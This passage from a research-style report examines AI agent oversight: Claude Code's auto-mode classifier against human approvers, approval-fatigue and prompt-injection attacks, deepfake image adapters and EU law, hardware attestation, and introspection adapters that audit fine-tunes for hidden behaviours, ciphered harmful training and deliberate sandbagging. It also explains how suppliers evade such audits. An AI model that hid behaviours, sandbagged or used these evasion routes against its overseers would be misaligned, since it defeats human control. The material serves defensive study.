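A classifier can also fail when the text of a command does not reveal its effect. For example, "make clean" deletes temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on instructions in a separate file. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with substitute models as agent and classifier, so its figures do not describe the product as shipped. On 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step, though the two ran in different agent software. On another 102 tasks, designed to hide the harm inside a tool, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode. The paper's own system,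 Caper, first runs each command in an isolated container, shows the approving model what changed, and undoes the change if the model rejects it. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier, harm fell to 10.0% on the first set and 6.9% on the second.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

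The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If each of the clinic's twenty accidental errors a year produced a prompt, staff who refused at the testers' overall rate would approve about 17 of them, and a classifier with an 89% block rate would allow about two.

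Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. It follows that 137 commands were stopped by both and 110 by neither. Adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have caught six of its 116 misses and raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The gap between people and the classifier is too large to be chance, but its size may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The inserted commands were also probably easy for the classifier to catch, because they came from outside the session and had no basis in what the user asked for, whereas an overeager agent's action usually has some connection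 to the task. The classifier missed 11% of the inserted commands and 17% of the real overeager actions, which fits this explanation, but 52 cases are too few to confirm it.

Anthropic then looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. A severity of 7 out of 10 corresponds to deleting rows from a production database. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action at least that severe that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode was optional at the time, so its users may have differed from other users in their habits or tasks. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many there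 were. The comparison supports the experiment but is not strong evidence on its own.

### Why people approve

Independent studies also find that people approve actions without looking, though none repeats Anthropic's experiment. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%). The difference remained after adjusting for how long and how often they had used agents, so warnings and training may help less than operators hope.

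There is also some evidence that individual reviewers change over time. Yu (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate for this code rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Yu considers habituation under a growing workload the better explanation, partly because reviews also took longer to arrive, though the reviewers may simply have learned to trust the agents.

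Even an attentive user may not find the information they need in an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files (some reports fell into both groups). Users who put effort into checking can also miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents, ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident whether or not they found defects in a task.

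People block considerably more overreach under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who were asked to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. The session was short and more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal, whereas in Claude Code a dangerous request may come after hundreds of harmless ones. The overreach was also milder, such as a $12 insurance policy, so the 59.6% and Anthropic's 13.6% do not measure the same thing.

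Yan's other two groups show that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. In one, a model handled the routine actions and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went too far, but users approved 46% of those seven. In the other, people wrote rules in advance, much like a capability profile, for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. This group saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18 but blocked only 39.6% of the overreach. In nine out of ten cases where an excessive action went ahead, the person had approved it when asked.

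An operator who keeps human approval could save it for a few consequential decisions and describe the effects of each. Metere's scheme does the first, requesting approval only for irreversible actions outside a verified skill's manifest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to illustrate why requesting approval for everything can backfire. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request until it reaches 20%. With C = 25, a system that refers every action to the reviewer lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, while one that refers 64% of actions lets through 42%. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and Turan has no human data to support the curve's shape. Anthropic's testers also tired, but they started at about 17%, far below the perfect reliability Turan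 assumes for a fresh reviewer.

### When someone chooses the action

The comparison with testers is good evidence that a classifier beats an inattentive person at stopping dangerous commands that nobody has disguised. It provides little evidence about how a classifier would handle a hostile party, who would choose a command because it looked harmless. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, makes a similar distinction in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but he worries more about prompt injection than about accidents and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about auto mode.

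Attackers can also exploit approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites researchers at Google DeepMind who anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action among fifty harmless ones. The attack succeeds 40% of the time if the system refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and fails if it refers 26%. A patient attacker can overcome the lower referral rate by sending more harmless actions.

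Anthropic did test auto mode against attacks. In one exercise, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across this set and a second, withheld set fell from 12% to 7%. On the withheld set, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, which suggests that the improvement extends beyond the examples Anthropic had seen. But Apollo ran the same withheld attacks before and after the change, so the result doesn't measure what an attacker could do after studying the strengthened classifier.

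Anthropic commissioned a prompt-injection evaluation from another company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. The classifier can account for only a little of this result, because the average success rate was 0.09% even with permission checks off. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, so they were new to all the models tested.

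The true success rate could be above zero even for attacks of the same kind, despite no successes in 720 attempts. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on that rate would be about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario probably resemble one another, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. Both limits also assume that future attacks come from the same source as the tested ones. Crosley recounts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher later reported, from a small number of runs, a successful attack that was not in this test set.

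The two results are compatible, as Crosley points out. A fixed test set measures resistance to the attacks in it, which is useful for comparing products or checking that an update has not made things worse. An adaptive attacker has no reason to use only those attacks, so what matters is the success rate of their best attack. To find out how auto mode would fare against such an attacker, an operator needs a test in which the attackers see the defence and have time to revise their attempts.

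Anthropic did not treat the researcher's report as a vulnerability to fix. According to Crosley, its position is that auto mode is a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, and that the real security boundary is operating-system isolation combined with control of outgoing network traffic. This is consistent with its earlier statements that auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure (the March post) and does not eliminate risk (the August post). The researcher still found the messages mixed, because Anthropic had also publicised the zero. Crosley thinks Anthropic's position is the honest one but that it should never have marketed the number as a property of the product. He advises developers to keep auto mode on and add isolation around it.

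Auto mode offers much less protection against the user, because it treats the user's messages as evidence of what they have authorised. *Ajar* (2026) tested tool calls by putting the instructions for them in the user's own input, and auto mode allowed every one. Anthropic's August post says the classifier should refuse some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even when the user requests them. But the user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand, and an administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

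## Malicious operators: harmful image adapters and who controls loading

A malicious operator removes a control to get the behaviour it blocks, whereas an administrator who turns auto mode off may only want fewer interruptions. One well-documented case is the use of adapters that make image models depict real people without their consent, apparently often to produce sexual images. Someone who runs an open image model on their own computer is both its operator and its user, so they alone decide whether to load such an adapter.

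### What the Oxford study counted

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how easy these adapters are to obtain. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face, two public repositories for models and adapters. They relied on names, tags, descriptions and download counts, and generated no images.

By December 2024, the model-sharing site Civitai held 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four-fifths also had a LoRA tag. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released the open image model Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

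Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Most of the subjects worked in film, television or music, but the tag also covered little-known people. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there. In a second search, across both repositories, the researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Flux and of Stable Diffusion, an older family of open models. About 2,080 of the variants depicted identifiable people, with 1,884 hosted on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face, and 96% of these depicted women.

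Some uploaders reported training adapters of this kind on as few as 20 photographs, and one online tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on consumer hardware. Private individuals are therefore exposed as well as public figures.

The download figure does not measure how many people used the adapters or how many images people made with them, since one person can download many adapters and one adapter can generate any number of images. The evidence of sexual intent is also indirect. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide what a model was for. The count also excludes adapters that people made and kept to themselves.

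### What Civitai removed and where it went

At the time of the study, Civitai's rule on real people covered the images the site displayed. It did not explicitly forbid an adapter that depicted someone without consent, so an adapter could stay up as long as its sample images were modest. Hugging Face had a stricter rule against any content published without the consent of the people it represents, but Hawkins and colleagues thought the site mostly acted on complaints.

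Civitai changed its policy in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. It had lost its card processor and had to suspend card payments from 23 May, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. On 22 May it announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove all models and images of real people, even innocuous ones, because specialist payment companies had made this a condition of further talks. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media reported that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, and predicted that the ban would hamper the making of such images "at least temporarily".

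The pressure worked on the company rather than on the uploaders, who had little income to lose. Hawkins and colleagues estimated that tips for all "Celebrity" models totalled about $1,500.

Civitai gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their files. Other users had already begun to organise an archive, and they put more than 5,000 models downloaded from Civitai on Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the 34,439 models that the Oxford researchers had counted, and a smaller share of what Civitai held by May, although the archive may well have favoured the most popular models. Many users also moved their models to another site, Tensor.Art, which had announced its own restrictions by July.

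Civitai could decide which files it hosted, but it could not control what people loaded. After it removed a file from the site, people could still load copies they had already downloaded.

### Apple's entitlement

Apple kept more control over adapter loading. Its Foundation Models framework lets apps use the language model built into Apple's operating systems, and version 26 of those systems allowed developers to add adapters. These adapters specialise a language model rather than the image models discussed above, so the framework is relevant here only for how it controls loading.

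To ship an adapter in an app, a developer needs an entitlement, a permission that Apple grants on request, according to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*. *Foundation Models Custom Adapter Diagnostics*, a developers' reference, explains that the adapter fails to load in the released app if the app's signed profile lacks the entitlement. Apple therefore grants the permission and writes the operating system that enforces it, the developer chooses the adapter, and the phone's owner chooses only whether to install the app.

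The entitlement shows who may ship adapters, but not what a given adapter does. Apple tells developers to evaluate the quality and safety of each adapter themselves. A developer with the entitlement could still ship a bad one, much as a signed skill in Metere's scheme can misbehave.

Each adapter also fits only one version of the system model, because training fits the matrices B and A to a particular W. When Apple changes W, the developer has to train a new adapter, so Apple controls when each adapter becomes obsolete. Adapters for an open model remain usable as long as someone keeps a copy of the old W. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins and colleagues wrote, although newer models had been available for a long time.

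Apple has since withdrawn the option. Its documentation lists version 26.0.0 of the training toolkit as the last release and says it does not work with version 27 of the operating systems. A reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, says that Apple no longer supports adapters from version 27 onward. Apple could do this because it supplies both the model and the system that runs it. Black Forest Labs and Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, cannot remove adapter support from copies of their models on other people's computers.

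Even on version 26, the entitlement protected phone owners from unapproved developers but did not stop malicious operators from running any adapter they liked on their own computers. Developers needed Apple's permission only to put an adapter on other people's devices, not to train it or test it locally. The toolkit included the model's files and could run them on a Mac or Linux machine.

### Why a local check cannot bind the operator

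Suppose the clinic's permission layer loads only adapters whose hashes are on an approved list. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The practice manager with the biased billing adapter could edit the list or the layer, or bypass both by loading the base model and the adapter in other software, since the weights are ordinary files on a disk they control.

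If the operator has the weights in usable form and the machine runs whatever software the operator chooses, the operator can tamper with the check or avoid invoking it. The check therefore meets neither of Anderson's first two requirements for a reference monitor.

Once the operator has switched off the gate that checks adapters, its accuracy makes no difference. Every bad adapter can load, whether the gate would have missed 5% of them or 0.01%. The same holds for safety filters on an image model's outputs and for watermarks that identify images as synthetic. Hawkins and colleagues recommend both measures to developers but concede that local users can run a model without its filters and may be able to remove watermarks.

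The check still stops mistakes, because a manager who downloads the wrong file by accident has no reason to disable it. But the clinic should not rely on it to stop a dishonest manager.

One can accept both conditions and still resist this conclusion by arguing that many people will not make the effort to get around a check. One can also change the conditions, by keeping the weights away from the operator or by restricting what the machine can do with them.

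### Friction

The Oxford figures give some support to the argument from effort. Only 2,804 people had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, while each model had about 430 downloads on average. Half of the uploaders had shared just one model each. The other half supplied about 96% of the models, including 975 from one user. Most people who obtained these adapters evidently took one made by somebody else. If the ready-made adapters disappear, those people will have to search harder or learn to train their own, and some will give up. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that repositories ban the prolific uploaders for this reason.

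Civitai's record on child sexual abuse material suggests that active enforcement can work. The site said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such material, and the Oxford researchers found no model there designed for photorealistic images of minors. However, such models usually circulate in more private places, so finding none on Civitai is weak evidence about how many exist.

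Friction gives less protection to someone targeted by a particular person. A former partner or classmate who wants images of a private individual would rarely find a ready-made adapter on a public site, so removing adapters from the site hardly affects them. They are also more motivated than a casual downloader. A single re-upload also removes the friction by making an adapter available to everyone again. The case for friction is therefore stronger for reducing the total number of images than for protecting one person from a determined operator.

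None of the counts above measures how many people gave up after Civitai's ban. That would require tracking the users, or at least comparing downloads across all the sites they moved to.

### Hosted models

When a provider hosts a model on its own servers, the operator can't access the weights. The operator also can't reach the provider's filters, which is why Hawkins and colleagues consider non-consensual depictions harder to make with hosted models. A provider that accepts fine-tuning jobs still has to audit what each operator's fine-tune has learned, and it can withhold some capabilities from operators.

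A customer can still search for requests that get past the filters, but has much less power than someone who owns the machine, because the provider can log the attempts, close the account and improve the filters. In the terms of the first section, a malicious customer of a hosted model has about the same access as an outside attacker.

However, the decision now rests with the provider, who may be careless or malicious. In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated sexualised images of real people, including minors. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) puts the number of nude images in the thousands, while *Sexual Deepfakes* (Entrevue, 2026) refers to millions of sexually explicit ones. Grok allowed this only briefly, according to *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* (UA.News, 2026), citing Politico. A provider can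 correct a hosted model for all its users at once, but nobody can do that for an adapter that thousands of people have downloaded.

Correction depends on the provider wanting it. Some websites exist to produce sexual images of people from ordinary photographs. These are also hosted services, and any filters they have serve the site's own purposes. So although hosting solves the problem of malicious customers, it doesn't stop a provider who intends harm.

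### Hardware attestation

Attestation is meant to limit what the operator can do with the weights while keeping them on the operator's machine. It relies on a chip with a secret signing key that the machine's owner cannot read. For the clinic, it would work roughly as follows.

1. The vendor delivers the base model in encrypted form, so the clinic's copy is useless without a key.
2. When the clinic starts the software that runs the model, the chip computes a hash of that software in a protected area of memory. The software in turn computes hashes of the base model and of each adapter that the clinic wants to load.
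3. The vendor's server sends a fresh random number n. The chip returns a signature over n and the hashes: Sign(n, H(software), H(model), H(adapters)).
4. The server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that n matches, which rules out an old recording, and that every hash is on the approved list.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key to the protected software, which never reveals it to the rest of the machine.

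If the manager edits the software to skip the adapter check, H(software) changes and the key does not arrive. If they open the model in other software, they find only encrypted data. The software must also refuse any adapter the manager tries to add later, or ask the server for a new approval, because a check at start-up covers only the adapters loaded by then.

This moves the trust boundary so that the operator's files and operating system lie outside it, while the chip, its manufacturer and the vendor's server lie inside. The operator still physically holds the chip, which gives them time and opportunities for attack that a remote outsider lacks. They could also gain access through a flaw in the approved software, without changing any hash.

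Attestation works only if the operator needs something that the verifier can withhold. In the clinic, this is the decryption key. The verifier has nothing to withhold with Stable Diffusion or Flux, because their weights are already public and run on any suitable computer. A vendor could use attestation for a future model whose weights it has never released unencrypted, but this would not affect the adapters that Hawkins and colleagues counted.

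Attestation, like Anderson's monitor, enforces the approved list but does not check whether the adapters on it are safe. Someone still has to test them, and under this arrangement the vendor decides which tests count. A clinic with an honest manager might reasonably object to giving a vendor that much control over software on its own server.

### What the EU has banned

The law can still threaten a penalty when no technical control can bind the operator. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification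 apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, as scheduled.

The duty falls on two groups, under different conditions. Providers, who put an AI system on the market or into service, break the law if they intend the system to produce such material. They also break it if they fail to take reasonable and adequate measures to prevent such material when the system's design makes it a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". The regulation's introductory recitals list possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Whether the measures are adequate depends on the state of the art and on foreseeable attempts to get around them.

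Deployers, who use an AI system under their own authority, violate the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of producing the material. The recitals exclude accidental generation and lawful uses of a system that lacks proper safeguards. The ban therefore covers deployers who act intentionally, and a local check cannot stop them. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, and the new regulation does not amend it. Someone who makes such images at home for private reasons may therefore fall outside the ban, though criminal law may still apply, according to the recitals.

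The law is less clear about adapters. The developer of an open image model could argue that it produces images of a particular person only after someone has trained an adapter, which is a significant technical modification. This argument is weaker when thousands of ready-made adapters can be downloaded, because loading one takes little skill. Neither the article nor its explanatory recital settles the question. The recital does say that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and it mentions open-source releases, which suggests that lawmakers expected less of a provider that cannot recall its model. It is also uncertain whether a person who uploads only an adapter has placed an "AI system" on the market. The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) that the Commission has published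 draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the bans, and companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. On the first day, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs. These companies control how people find and install the apps, so the requests are an attempt to make that harder. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue, expects the ban to "make the use and creation of this type of content more difficult".

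Enforcement started slowly. UA.News, citing the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible on 2 December. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities that the AI Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. Even a fully staffed authority will find it easier to act against a website or an app store than against someone running a downloaded model offline, because no provider can report that person and any logs stay in their hands.

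## Untrusted fine-tunes: one audit under two threat models

An honest operator who loads other people's adapters still needs to know what those adapters do, and ordinary testing can miss a behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase. The operator can also ask the fine-tuned model what it has learned. Models answer unreliably by default, so Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a LoRA adapter that makes fine-tuned versions of a base model describe their learned behaviours in plain language.

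### Training one adapter on hundreds of known behaviours

The method needs examples where the right answer is known, so Shenoy and colleagues prepared 682 fine-tunes (fine-tuned copies of a base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B Instruct) in eight categories and chose a behaviour for each copy. One copy introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, another played down fire risks, and another brought up tidal pools whatever the subject. Some behaviours needed a trigger, and others came with harmless distractors. The researchers also removed superficial clues, for example by adding false triggers that led to normal answers.

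They then trained a single introspection adapter, A, across these fine-tunes. At each step, they loaded a fine-tune's own adapter Δᵢ, which stayed fixed, and added A on top. They asked a general question x, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics, and adjusted A to make the correct description y more probable. Training therefore minimises

loss(A) = −average of log p(y | x), computed with the weights M + Δᵢ + A,

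where M is the base model. M and A are the same for every fine-tune, so when two fine-tunes answer the same question differently, the difference must come from their Δᵢ. After training, an auditor can add A to any new fine-tune of the same base model.

Shenoy and colleagues added a refinement stage to reduce false reports. They held back 10% of the behaviours, collected the adapter's reports on them, and had a language model score each report from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least two points lower, and paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard training method, to make the better report in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Correct reports became more frequent, including on unfamiliar kinds of model. Shenoy and colleagues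 suggest that this is because DPO suppresses false reports, but they counted only correct reports in their comparison.

### Results on 68 test models

AuditBench, a public benchmark, supplied 56 of the test models. Each has one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden loyalty to a country, and was trained not to admit it. A language-model agent investigates each model with an auditing tool and makes ten guesses, succeeding if any is right. With the introspection adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads the model's internals. The test is generous, because a real auditor would still have to work out which of the ten guesses was right.

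Nine more models simulate an attack through a fine-tuning service. They learned a cipher from their training data and then learned to answer harmful requests written in it, so anyone inspecting the data would find only harmless or unreadable text. For each model, another language model condensed 100 self-reports into five guesses. The guesses included the real behaviour in 57.8% of runs, and for seven of the nine models they did so at least once in five runs. The reports mentioned the loss of refusals but not the cipher. In one published example, the first guess was that the model played down medical emergencies, a common false report that would alarm a clinic, and the second guess was correct.

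Another test model had 52 habits that all served one hidden aim, to score well with the system that graded it during training. The adapter revealed 16 of the habits, compared with two without it, but never revealed the aim.

The last two models came from the UK AI Security Institute, which had trained them to underperform deliberately, or "sandbag". Ten earlier detection methods had failed on them. With the introspection adapter, 33.0% of their responses claimed some form of sandbagging, although the details were wrong. On comparable AuditBench models, which do not sandbag, 15.8% of responses made the same claim. That false-report rate limits how much one response can prove. If 5% of the fine-tunes an operator audits really sandbag, the probability that a model does so, given one response claiming it, is

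(0.05 × 0.330) / (0.05 × 0.330 + 0.95 × 0.158) ≈ 0.10.

Asking more questions helps only if the model's errors vary from one answer to the next. Shenoy and colleagues list the high rate of false reports as a limitation. When a model has no implanted behaviour, the adapter tends to produce descriptions from its own training set, especially on the unmodified base model.

The audit is also weaker at finding behaviours that were in the base model before adapter training. In a test with two AuditBench behaviours, the adapter reported them in 22% and 26% of responses when fine-tuning added them later, but in only 8% and 10% when the base model already had them.

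### Where the trust boundary lies

The same audit can serve two deployments with different trust boundaries. In one, a fine-tuning provider wants to know whether a customer's data has taught the model something harmful. In the other, a firm downloads finished weights from a supplier it does not trust. The clinic could be the auditor in the second case, or the suspect in the first if its manager submitted falsified billing records for training.

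| | Provider trains on a customer's data | Firm downloads a supplier's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the trust boundary | Base model, training software, finished weights, audit | The firm's own base model, audit and software |
| Outside the trust boundary | The training data | The training data, the training process and the finished weights |
| Who can act after calibration | The customer, through the data | The supplier, through anything in the file |
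| What they may know of the audit | That it exists, and perhaps its verdicts | Possibly everything, if the introspection adapter is public |

Calibration here means training the introspection adapter on fine-tunes with known behaviours. The auditor then assumes that what the adapter learned also applies to the fine-tune under audit.

Other researchers have since shown that a supplier who controls the weights can defeat the audit without changing the model's behaviour. Keshav Shenoy, the lead author, replied to them that his team had meant the method for a provider that runs the fine-tuning itself. The attack does not undermine the audit in that setting, because the customer never touches the weights. But the paper recommends introspection adapters for auditing fine-tuned models in general, so a clinic could reasonably have read it as advice about models it downloads.

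To avoid this misunderstanding, anyone who publishes an audit should say who can act after calibration, what they can access, and whether they know of the audit. After the audit, a hash check can stop the supplier from substituting another file, but it cannot reveal what the supplier did to the file before the clinic received it.

A customer's knowledge of the audit matters even when the provider runs the training. Nobody designed the 68 test models to defeat an introspection adapter. The AuditBench models had learned to resist ordinary questioning, and the cipher attacks followed a procedure from 2024. The 57.8% therefore measures success against a fixed set of attacks, like the prompt-injection result for Claude Code's auto mode. A customer who adapted their data to the audit might evade it more often, and two of the nine ciphers already escaped detection in every run. The provider can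 at least keep its introspection adapter private and limit the number of attempts. Shenoy and colleagues have published theirs, so a supplier of Llama fine-tunes can run the audit on a model before releasing it.

A clinic that wants to use a supplier's work could ask for the training data and have a trusted party do the fine-tuning, which would put the weights back inside the trust boundary. If the supplier refuses, the clinic can still test how the finished model behaves. The attack on the audit leaves behaviour unchanged, so it doesn't make these tests less informative. However, they can still miss rare triggers and models that behave differently when tested. Inspecting adapters one by one also doesn't show how they behave together.

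### How reliable the self-reports are

The audit's results vary widely between fine-tunes, even without any attempt to deceive it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the published introspection adapter on eight fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each model each of 100 questions five times and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the target behaviour. The adapter scored 100% on a model that inserted French phrases into English replies and 0% on one that switched entirely to French after a trigger.

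When the adapter failed, it usually described something else confidently. These false reports made up 59% of its responses across the eight models, and at least 99% on two of them. An auditor who repeated the question to those two models would have become more confident in a wrong answer. Even correct reports often named the right behaviour but made up the condition that triggers it.

An audit's result can depend on how the fine-tune was trained as well as on what it learned. When Kutsyk and Zieliński trained the French-phrase behaviour with a different LoRA configuration, the adapter's success rate fell from 100% to 10%. The same change raised the rate for one of three other behaviours, lowered it for another and barely affected the third, so an auditor cannot simply correct for it. A provider can reduce this problem by using the same configuration for customers' jobs as for calibration.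 A firm that downloads weights has to accept the supplier's configuration, so it can face the problem even when the supplier is honest.

Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate reporting adapter for each model under audit. They compare the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with those on neutral prompts, then train the adapter to keep the difference active while the model answers questions about itself. This raised the average success rate from 39% to 66% and cut false reports from 59% to 29% of responses. Six independent raters who checked the labels also found fewer false reports than with the introspection adapter, but by a smaller factor of 1.3 to 1.7. A provider has the fine-tuning data the method needs, but a supplier could withhold it or send a cleaned version.

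Part of the difficulty is that simple self-reports often have error rates too high for real audits, according to *Did you lie?* (2026). The paper presents evidence that Llama 3.3 70B, the base model in most of Shenoy and colleagues' experiments, describes itself unreliably both as released and after training with a known hidden objective. Auditors may be able to detect unreliable reports from the model's internals. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes models that learned to make choices for fictitious characters. When a model reported its learned preferences accurately, the parts of the network that mattered for the report overlapped more with those that mattered for the choices. This setting is narrow, and such a check would still inspect weights that an untrusted supplier controls.

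### Improved introspection adapters

Most fine-tunes have no deliberately hidden behaviour, but training may have weakened their safety by accident. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied this with 213 public adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B-it. They measured how far each adapter changed the model's compliance with harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud. They then trained introspection adapters to report whether the model had become safer or riskier in each category.

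Their design, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter, separates what fine-tuning changed from what was already there. Take one layer with base weights W, input x and a fine-tuning adapter that adds Δh to the output. An ordinary introspection adapter adds a further term computed from x:

h = Wx + Δh + BAx.

The delta-aware version computes its contribution from the base output and the fine-tuning change separately:

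h = Wx + B₁A₁ n(Wx) + B₂A₂ n(Δh),

where n puts each input on a standard scale and training sets the A and B matrices. The adapter can therefore respond directly to Δh, which carries the information the auditor wants.

The delta-aware adapter improved only modestly on the ordinary one. Yoshida and colleagues averaged several accuracy measures across the two base models, and on new fine-tunes in familiar safety categories the delta-aware adapter scored 52.1 and the ordinary one 51.9. On new fine-tunes in new categories, the scores were 41.3 and 35.3. There, the delta-aware adapter judged the direction of change correctly 56.3% of the time on Qwen and 51.9% on Gemma, while always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%. A simple classifier reading the model's activations also beat the delta-aware adapter on new categories when the fine-tunes were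 familiar. Yoshida and colleagues accept that the classification results show no clear practical advantage for introspection, though an introspection adapter can also describe the change in words. The delta-aware adapter's written reports were better than the ordinary one's in every setting they tested.

Another improvement addresses the shortage of training examples. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an ordinary introspection adapter quickly memorised the 520 fine-tunes in its training set. They created extra examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tunes,

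θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, with λ between 0 and 1,

and asking for a description that combined both behaviours. On AuditBench models built from Qwen3-14B, this raised the share of correct reports by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%. On the most difficult group of models, the gain was only 0.36 points. These figures count correct reports and do not show whether false ones became rarer.

Boëlle and colleagues suggest that a private introspection adapter could certify openly released fine-tunes. Keeping the adapter private would make it harder for a supplier to test a model against the audit in advance, but the supplier would still control the weights. They varied the training configuration and tested models trained not to confess, but they did not test models whose supplier had altered the finished weights to mislead the audit.

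## Outside attackers: malicious skills on agent marketplaces

A skill's publisher has much the same advantage as a supplier of finished weights. The publisher controls the whole file and can test it against public scanners before release. Making a skill also takes less expertise than making an adapter, because a page of written instructions can be enough.

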